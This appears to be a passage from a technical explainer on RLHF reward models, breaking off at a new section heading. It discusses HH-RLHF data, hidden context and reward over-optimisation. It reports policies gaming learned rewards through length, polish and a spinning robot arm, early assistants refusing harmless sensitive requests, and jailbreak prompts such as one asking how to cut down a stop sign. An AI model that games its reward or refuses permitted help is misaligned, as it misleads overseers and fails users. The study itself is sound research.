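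In the helpfulness job, workers asked a chatbot for help with any text-only task, such as answering a question or discussing a plan. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the red-teaming job, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The researchers treated that response as the worse one when training their reward models. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper, describes the same division of the data.

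The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, and later batches added 74,000 and 2,000, respectively. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They dropped every comparison in which the worker reported the weakest degree of preference. Such near-ties would be especially informative about a trade-off, because people are nearly indifferent when a gain on one attribute just offsets a loss on the other.

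The researchers write that too much focus on avoiding harm leads to safe responses that ignore what the person needs, and too much focus on helpfulness leads to assistance with harmful plans. This conflict also appeared in their reward models, since a model trained on only one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other.

### What the pooled labels leave open

Workers in both jobs were never asked to judge how much harm a given amount of help would justify. Responses to ordinary requests seldom differ in harm, so the helpfulness labels carry little information about how much harm should count against a response. With red-teaming prompts, the more helpful response is often also the more harmful one. The worse-than-chance result is evidence of this, since it means a helpfulness model usually scored the more harmful response higher. But workers comparing responses to these prompts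 were instructed to consider only harm.

The gap therefore differs from the one in the running example, where accuracy and polish did not conflict in any pair. HH-RLHF has pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but it lacks judgements that take both into account. The gap is probably not total, because some requests in the helpfulness set must have been borderline, and a worker may have marked down a dangerous answer as unhelpful.

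A small example shows what this leaves open. Suppose that help and harm come in units. In the helpfulness set, no response does any harm, and people's choices correspond to a reward gap of 1 for each unit of help. In the red-teaming set, each unit of help brings one unit of harm, and people's choices correspond to a gap of 1 for each unit of harm, in favour of the less harmful response. Two very different reward models fit both sets perfectly:

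- The one-rule model scores every response as help minus twice the harm. On ordinary prompts the harm is zero, so the score equals the help. On red-teaming prompts help and harm are equal, so the score is minus the harm.
- The sorting model first classifies the prompt. It scores responses to ordinary prompts by help alone, and responses to red-teaming prompts by harm alone.

A question about how to open a locked door without a key could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own house. The sorting model classifies it as red-teaming.

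| Response | Help | Harm | Score from the one-rule model | Score from the sorting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Partial answer | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-rule model ranks the partial answer first and the refusal last, while the sorting model ranks the refusal first and the full answer last. If the sorting model had classified the request as ordinary, the scores would be 3, 2 and 0, and the full answer would rank first. The training labels don't favor any of these rankings over the others.

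The one-rule model's fixed penalty for harm is a weaker reason to choose it than it may seem, because the penalty's size, 2, comes from the instructions. Researchers asked workers in the red-teaming job to ignore help, and they did. The one-rule model still adds 1 for help everywhere, so it has to subtract 2 for harm to reach the observed total of −1. The penalty also depends on how consistently the workers chose. A total of −1 is a gap of 1 between two responses that differ by one unit, which means that 73% of workers choose the less harmful one. If they had found harm harder to judge and the figure had been 62%, the gap would be 0.5 and the penalty would be 1.5, even if people minded harm just as much.

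A real reward model may be unsure how to classify a prompt and blend the two scores. If it gives weight $p$ to the red-teaming score, the blend is

$$\hat r = (1-p) \times \text{help} - p \times \text{harm}$$

and one unit of harm cancels $p/(1-p)$ units of help. In the example, the full answer wins when $p$ is below 0.57, the partial answer wins between 0.57 and 0.89, and the refusal wins above that. The price of harm then depends on how much the prompt resembles a red-teaming prompt. Rephrasing the question about the door in a more suspicious way could move the winner from the full answer to the refusal, although none of the three responses has become more or less dangerous.

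### Whether reward models sort prompts

Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may learn "to first classify the data and then choose a score depending on the distribution". They found that large models could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from the pooled data and were less sensitive than small models to the balance between the two. When they increased the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They think that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

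Prompts from the two sets are easy to tell apart. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues measured how far a language model's internal activations for a prompt lay from its usual activations for helpfulness prompts. Given one random prompt from each set, they could use this distance to identify the red-teaming prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method had used no red-teaming prompts. When they added ten examples of harmful prompts, the figure rose to 94%.

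Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained reward models on the original pooled labels and found that the models identified the type of prompt, then scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and to harmless prompts by helpfulness.

Sorting works well for requests that are plainly ordinary or plainly harmful, which are probably most of what users type. Even for plainly harmful requests, though, the labels don't capture a skill Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to have, which they call "hostage negotiation". The assistant would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. In the example's units, such a response might offer 2 units of help and no harm. The one-rule model would score it 2, well above a refusal, but the sorting model would score both the response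 and the refusal 0.

The researchers blame the way they collected the data. Workers always chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from it, so later turns contained few good responses to harmful requests. The models therefore learned what to avoid but little about how best to respond. In early trials of the opposite instruction, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful response, and this led to labelling errors.

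### Breaking the link between prompt and objective

To study conflicting objectives, Siththaranjan and colleagues needed data in which the prompt did not reveal the objective. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of HH-RLHF by the opposite objective, so that some red-teaming prompts had helpfulness labels and some ordinary prompts had harmlessness labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels in a second experiment, on what happens when a rater's objective also influences which prompts the rater writes. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and varied the share of prompts that matched the objective. At a share of 1, helpfulness labels occur only on ordinary prompts and harmlessness labels only on red-teaming prompts, as in the original data. At 0.5, the prompt carries no information about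 the objective. The reward models received the objective as an input but not the type of prompt. They had to predict, for example, which response to a red-teaming prompt a rater would choose when judging by helpfulness.

They compared three designs, all built on fixed Llama-3-8B embeddings, as in their first experiment:

- The base model appends the objective to the embedding and passes everything through one network. Since the objective is one number among thousands, and the prompt usually gives the same information, the network can largely ignore it.
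- The multihead model passes the text through a shared network and then through one of two separate output networks, or heads. The objective decides which head produces the score, so the model cannot ignore it.
- The adversarial model adds a third network, which tries to guess the objective from the output of the shared network. Training reverses the sign of this network's corrections before they reach the shared network, which pushes the shared network to discard whatever makes the guess possible. Because objective and prompt type are linked in the training data, this should remove information about the type of prompt.

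The accuracies below are for unseen mismatched comparisons, in which the objective differs from the one that usually goes with the prompt.

| Share of prompts matching the objective | Mismatched comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
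| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When training includes some mismatched comparisons, a better design can make up for having far fewer of them. The adversarial model trained with 3,000 mismatched comparisons slightly outperforms the base model trained with 9,000. Without any, all three designs score just below 55%, and the adversarial model does worst. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expected this failure because data without mismatched comparisons probably violate the positivity condition.

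The designs make better use of mismatched comparisons but cannot replace them. At a share of 1, the helpfulness head trains only on ordinary prompts, so the training loss does not depend on how it scores responses to red-teaming prompts. Discarding the prompt type makes the head's inputs more similar across the two kinds of prompt, but it does not show which features of a response matter for helpfulness on both. A few thousand mismatched comparisons provide that information, because the loss rises whenever the model relies on a feature that does not carry over.

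A developer with only the original data would not notice the failure. On matched comparisons at a share of 1, the adversarial model reaches 68.4% and the base model 64.1%, so the developer would choose the adversarial model even though it is slightly worse on the mismatched comparisons.

The drop in the table may overstate the effect of missing comparisons, because people labelled the original, matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label comparisons by the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with the raters only 63% of the time. At a share of 1, a reward model has never trained on GPT-3.5's labels, so some of its errors on the mismatched test may come from the change of labeller. Having GPT-3.5 label the matched comparisons as well would separate the two effects.

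Some knowledge can also carry over without any overlap, although the missing comparisons mean this isn't guaranteed. The helpfulness models trained by Bai and colleagues did much worse than chance on the harmlessness test. If their scores for responses to red-teaming prompts had been meaningless, they would have been right about half the time, so what they had learned on ordinary prompts still helped them recognise helpful answers to harmful ones.

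### When raters pursue different objectives

Relabelling fills the gap in the data, but two comparisons with similar prompts may now have labels from opposite objectives, and an ordinary reward model has no input that indicates which objective the rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not available to the reward model. The rater's identity or passing mood can also be hidden context.

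A Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count if the model can give each response its own score, labels are unlimited, and every pair is equally likely to appear in the data. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response from the set.

Suppose that 60% of raters judge the three answers about the locked door by help alone, 40% judge them by harm alone, and nobody makes mistakes. The full answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the partial answer beats the refusal 60% of the time, so the fitted scores put the full answer first and the refusal last. If 60% of raters judge by harm instead, the order reverses. The partial answer never scores highest, although many people might consider it the best compromise. The size of the harm also makes no difference, because every rater would make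 the same choices if the full answer did a hundred times as much harm.

The ranking can also go against the majority. In an example from the proofs, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value response B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values response C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. But 90% of raters prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, while A's is 0.57. The reward model therefore scores B above A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to select a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head.

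Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the scores usually rank responses by their average value. If it affects some responses more than others, no method that uses only the comparisons can always recover that ranking. Their proofs include two examples in which raters split evenly between two responses, but the response with the higher average value differs between the examples.

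Hidden context is a separate problem from missing comparisons. The Borda theorem assumes that every pair appears in the data, so the failure it describes does not depend on missing comparisons. In the original HH-RLHF data, the context was barely hidden, because reward models could infer the objective from the prompt. But those data lacked ordinary prompts judged for harm, red-teaming prompts judged for help, and prompts judged for both. A developer can address hidden context by recording each rater's objective or by training separate reward and cost models. Neither step reveals how people would weigh help against harm, so someone still has to ask them.

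To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. The range is wide where raters with different objectives disagree. A measure of how much of the variation in scores the text explains was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The method would not reliably flag a missing comparison, because it learns from disagreement among labels, and if nobody has judged a kind of response by both objectives, there is no disagreement to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that it does not measure uncertainty from limited data.

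### Refusals and jailbreaks as evidence

A reward model that sorts prompts into red-teaming and ordinary requests could reward a policy for refusing a harmless request that resembles red-teaming, or for complying with a harmful request that looks ordinary. Language models have made both mistakes, but these can also have other causes.

Bai and colleagues report that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and learning to give it is easier than learning to be helpful. By the end of training, the policy's scores on red-teaming prompts were near the top of the range in the comparison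 data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within it.

The missing comparisons probably contributed, because the labels did little to reward anything better than a refusal. But the researchers partly solved the problem by training the policy on more helpfulness prompts, which added no trade-off comparisons, so the balance of prompts must also have been part of the cause. They also found that shifting the emphasis between the two goals could produce policies that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or nearly always engaged with them. In effect, the developer's settings determined how much help the policy gave up to avoid harm, which the comparisons did not specify.

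A later reward model from the same project made the opposite mistake on ordinary questions. In a separate test, Bai and colleagues found three cases in which this model was confidently wrong, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. A model that judges answers to ordinary prompts by how helpful they seem would behave this way. The researchers offer another explanation for the election question, noting that people had written the misleading answer and the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

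Evidence on harmful compliance comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one. In one pair, the prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Reward models trained in the standard way gave the harmful response the higher score at these rates:

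| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers attribute the 25.1% rate to hidden context. One version of their distributional method, which uses the low end of each response's range of scores, reduced the rate to 13.4% but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

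A sorting model might classify the stop-sign prompt as ordinary. But these rates are not evidence of sorting, because half the data had been relabelled so that sorting would not work. The table gives no rate for a model trained on the original pooled labels. Testing such a model on the same 187 pairs would show whether it fails more often when a harmful request looks ordinary.

Among more recent work, a 2025 experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar comes closest to tracing such failures to missing comparisons, because it directly varies how many are missing. But they measured only how well reward models predict labels and did not train a policy, so the experiment does not show whether missing comparisons lead to refusals or harmful answers.

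Two findings from 2026 suggest that current reward models err in different directions. The harmlessness model in *Which Preferences to Train On?* scored refusals of innocent questions too highly, while Verhoeven and colleagues' models seldom predicted that a person would choose a refusal unless they had been trained on that comparison. The difference could come from the raters, their instructions, or how often the training pairs set a refusal against a useful answer. Neither paper varied that frequency on its own.

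## How optimisation exploits the undetermined direction

A reward model's wrong weights start to matter when a developer trains a policy on its scores. In the running example, the true reward is 1.25 per unit of accuracy minus 0.25 per unit of polish, but gradient descent on the comparisons produced weights of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for polish. Maximising the learned reward can raise or lower the policy's true reward, depending on how accuracy and polish vary together in the policy's own responses.

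### How the average response moves

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given prompt is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the learned reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the training objective, which becomes

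$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. In this ideal form, optimisation only reweights responses that the reference policy already produces. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulates this by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its scaled score.

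Now suppose that the attributes of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with average $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. If the learned weights are $\hat w$, the optimum multiplies the probability of a response with attributes $a$ by $e^{\hat w \cdot a/\beta}$. Completing the square shows that the result is another normal distribution with the same covariance and a new average:

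$$m + \frac{1}{\beta}\, S\hat w$$

With true weights $w^*$, the true reward therefore changes by $w^{*\top} S \hat w/\beta$. Call an increase of 1 in $1/\beta$ one unit of optimisation. If accuracy and polish each have a variance of 1, a unit of optimisation has these effects in the running example:

| Correlation of accuracy and polish in the policy's responses | Change in accuracy | Change in polish | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
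|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.82 | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.78 |
| 0.5 | +0.55 | +0.95 | +0.91 | +0.45 |
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.90 | +0.82 | −0.10 |
| −0.5 | −0.35 | +0.85 | +0.73 | −0.65 |

The learned reward rises in every row, so a developer watching only the scores would notice little difference. The true reward changes by $-0.10 + 1.10\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, and falls only when $\rho$ is below about 0.09. At a correlation of 0.8, optimisation favours polish almost exclusively, but the policy still becomes more accurate because its polished responses tend to be accurate. The wrong weights do harm only when the correlation that held in training breaks down in the policy's responses.

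### When the training data protect the policy

The matrix $S$ describes the responses that the policy writes, and $\Sigma$ describes the pairs that annotators compared. If the developer builds each pair by sampling two responses from the reference policy, then $\Sigma = 2S$. An undetermined direction $v$ satisfies $\Sigma v = 0$, so it also satisfies $Sv = 0$, which means that the reference policy never produces the trade-off that $v$ represents. Adding any multiple of $v$ to the learned weights therefore does not change the optimum.

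This protection disappears when the pairs come from other models. In pairs from unequal models, like those for Olmo 3, the correlation between accuracy and polish could be 0.95. The policy in training is a single model, and if its accuracy and polish vary independently from one response to the next, their correlation in its outputs is zero. The table shows that the true reward falls in that case. The correlation is unlikely to be that low in real policies, since a model's responses are probably both more accurate and more polished when it understands the prompt well.

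### When accuracy reaches a ceiling

With normally distributed attributes, the true reward moves in a straight line as $1/\beta$ grows, so it cannot rise first and fall later. For other distributions, the line can bend. A general rule gives its slope at any point:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}(r, \hat r)$$

The covariance between true and learned reward is calculated across the current policy's responses. Training stops helping when this covariance reaches zero, even if it was strongly positive at the start.

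Accuracy usually has an upper limit, because a question has only so many relevant facts and the model knows only some of them. Polish is easier to increase, since a model can always add another transition or a warmer opening. We can represent this limit by keeping the correlation at 0.8 and removing every response whose accuracy is more than two units above the centre of the distribution. The changes below are relative to the reference policy.

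| $1/\beta$ | Accuracy | Polish | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.65 | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.60 |
| 2 | +1.11 | +1.54 | +1.49 | +1.00 |
| 4 | +1.58 | +2.56 | +2.46 | +1.34 |
| 8 | +1.85 | +4.07 | +3.85 | +1.30 |
| 16 | +1.97 | +6.76 | +6.28 | +0.77 |
| 32 | +2.01 | +11.98 | +10.98 | −0.48 |

The true reward peaks when $1/\beta$ is about 5.3. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 6.6, which is what best-of-n selection reaches with about 2,000 responses. By then almost every response is close to the accuracy ceiling, so the remaining differences in score come from polish, which people mildly dislike. Each further unit of optimisation lowers the true reward by up to 0.08. At about 26 units, the true reward is back to its starting value, although the learned reward has risen by more than 9.

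In this example, the reward model's weights never change, and neither does its fit to the comparisons. Early in the policy's training, its responses can become both more accurate and more polished, as in the training pairs, but later they can only become more polished.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Accuracy and polish may also compete directly, because in an answer of fixed length, words used for style leave less room for facts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what optimisation does under such limits when the reward omits some of what people value.

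In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time, and each attribute has a minimum. The agent maximises a proxy for utility that depends on only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

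The minimum might be tolerable, and the second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is some incomplete proxy for which this doesn't happen.

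They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. None of the four attributes can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement, the proxy rises throughout, but utility rises only until all four attributes equal 5, for a total of 20. Utility then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero.

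The theorem does not apply directly to the running example, because the learned reward gives accuracy a small weight instead of none, people dislike polish, and the KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches an extreme. But the resource constraint helps explain why a correlation can reverse. A strong writer can beat a weak one on both accuracy and polish, but a policy at the limit of its ability can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

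In theory, severe harm can occur without omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy is correct everywhere except at one state, an intermediate step towards the real goal. The proxy gives that state a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the agent goes on to the goal, it must spend a long time in an unrewarding state, so it earns a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

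### Robots with accurate reward models and bad policies

Experiments with simulated robots give the clearest evidence that a reward model with good test accuracy can still produce a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three main tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*: touching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which they used to compute the preference labels.

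To get behaviour of varying quality, they took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. This resembles pairing strong and weak language models, because the better robot tends to be better in most respects. They compared every pair of runs in sets of 40, 120 and 324, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They then trained a small neural network on the comparisons and a robot policy on the network's scores. With the largest set, they found:

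| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so weak optimisation cannot explain the failures. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one scored 3.4.

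The feeding robot's mistake closely resembles one caused by a missing trade-off comparison. Most runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. In those runs, moving the spoon towards the back of the head always brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward that movement. A policy that maximised this reward carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Comparing a spoon at the mouth with one behind the head would have exposed the error, but few runs moved the spoon that far.

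The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In training, fast movement correlated slightly with success, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight, which hardly mattered at the speeds in the comparisons. But the spinning arm moved much faster than anything in the data, so speed's contribution to the score outweighed everything else. A policy can therefore exploit a small error by producing an extreme value of one attribute, as well as by combining attributes in a new way.

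Success at the feeding task rose from 6% to 44% and then 60% as the number of comparisons grew, while success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. On the reaching task, the largest set of comparisons gave the highest test accuracy but also the lowest true reward.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Distractors.** These are inputs, such as joint angles, that do not affect the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the reaching robot, roughly in proportion to how many they removed. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the reward model needs.
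- **Noise.** Simulated users who sometimes chose the worse run made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In one set of tests, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data.
- **Model capacity.** Larger networks improved steadily only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training runs but further from it on the runs that the new policy produced.
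- **Hidden inputs.** When the reward model could not observe what happened to the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view.

As the finding about capacity illustrates, a more flexible network can match the true reward more closely where there are labels and still make larger errors elsewhere.

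The result was different in a further task, where a simulated cheetah earns reward almost entirely for forward speed. The reward model received speed as a direct input, and with only one attribute that mattered much, there was little room for a wrong trade-off. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward no longer strongly favoured the worse policy.

Letting the policy generate new comparisons did not solve the problem in a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and trained further on the resulting comparisons. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low.

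### A glass of water that predicts success

The robots' inputs have many correlations, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one of them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted known correlations in six simple grid-world tasks. In three of the tasks, the agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In most training runs, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water predicts success, but an agent that learns to value calm water can get it by standing still anywhere.

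The researchers limited poor runs to 10% of the data, reasoning that real datasets contain few serious failures. This also removed most runs in which the agent stopped in the wrong place, the runs that distinguish being in calm water from reaching the goal.

With 300 comparisons, ordinary training succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In a task with a lava barrier, the average return over five seeds was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues report that performance depended mainly on how many seeds ended up with the false goal. We would expect this if the comparisons leave a direction nearly undetermined and the starting weights set it.

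The researchers also tested a method that chooses which runs to rank next and sorts them into a single order, which yields many more comparisons. In the lava task, it raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. In a separate test with 25 seeds, 2 runs failed, compared with 6 for ordinary training. They call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

Ordinary training with 900 comparisons still failed on some seeds. It needed 1,500 to match the new method's consistency, ten times as many as the new method's initial pairs. Since more data of the same kind eventually worked, the informative runs must have been present but rare.

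The same concern applies to language models, because training changes the responses that a reward model has to score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. On data like their training data, each type was more accurate in about half of the experiments. When prompts or responses came from a different source, both types lost accuracy, but the ordinary models were more accurate than the implicit ones in over 90% of the experiments.

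The difference carried over to the policies trained with these reward models. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model to label new responses during two further rounds of DPO. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained with the implicit one. As with the two POLAR reward models, reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data produced policies of different quality. The experiment does not identify which attributes caused the difference.

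### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers measured the rise and fall of true reward before anyone traced it to particular attributes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score.

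The gold score first rose, then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. According to the formulas, best-of-n selection loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence at which they peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it also predicted the results at 60,000.

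"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives two reasons why the true reward can fall short of the learned score. If the learned score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises with the learned score. When the true reward falls instead, the paper suggests the main reason is that the policy has left the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may infer that this continues without limit.

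The ceiling on accuracy produces a similarly shaped curve for a similar reason. The training pairs in this experiment came from the policy's own responses, so the comparisons cover the directions in which the policy first moves, which also fits with an early rise. But the researchers did not break the gold model's single score down into attributes. An undetermined trade-off would produce these curves, and other errors at the edge of the data could too.

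In this experiment, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training stop sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings. Similarly, in the example with the ceiling, a penalty can stop the policy near the peak but cannot correct its direction.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these judgements with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula.

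Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. They prove that if the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit that the data impose by only 37%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gold score that a policy reached grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, however, $\log M$ itself fitted almost equally well.

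If the attributes are normally distributed, optimising the learned reward to a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy changes the true reward by $c\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across the reference policy's responses, and $c$ is its correlation with the learned reward across those responses. In the running example, $c$ is 0.75 when accuracy and polish have a correlation of 0.8, so the wrong weights lose a quarter of the possible gain. When accuracy and polish are independent, $c$ is −0.09, so optimisation lowers the true reward.

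The limit set by $M$ concerns scarce data. Aouad and colleagues' theory gives each response its own independent reward, so it has no attributes that could be confused with one another. In their experiments, larger datasets contained more prompts of the same kind, with response pairs from the same model. The results therefore do not show what a developer would gain by adding a missing kind of comparison.

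### Longer answers

Length was the first attribute that researchers found a policy exploiting on a large scale. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (comparisons generated by a language model). They grouped responses by length and measured how much reward rose within each group to estimate the share of the improvement that length does not explain.

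| Dataset | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Training pairs in which the longer response won | Correlation of length with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewards responses for approaching a target length. A language-model judge preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judge may favour long answers, but that should affect both figures.

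The WebGPT comparisons included this trade-off. The shorter response won about 44% of them, so the reward model had thousands of examples of shorter answers that people preferred. But its accuracy on held-out pairs was only 61.5%. It probably could not detect much of what made an answer good and relied on length instead, as a model with a noisy measure of accuracy relies on polish.

Balancing the data gave mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The policy wrote shorter answers than before training, and the judge preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

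The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that smaller models rely more on length when they extrapolate. Correcting for length changed the balance between KL divergence and quality but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy penalised for one easily produced attribute can still exploit another.

### Answers that convince without being correct

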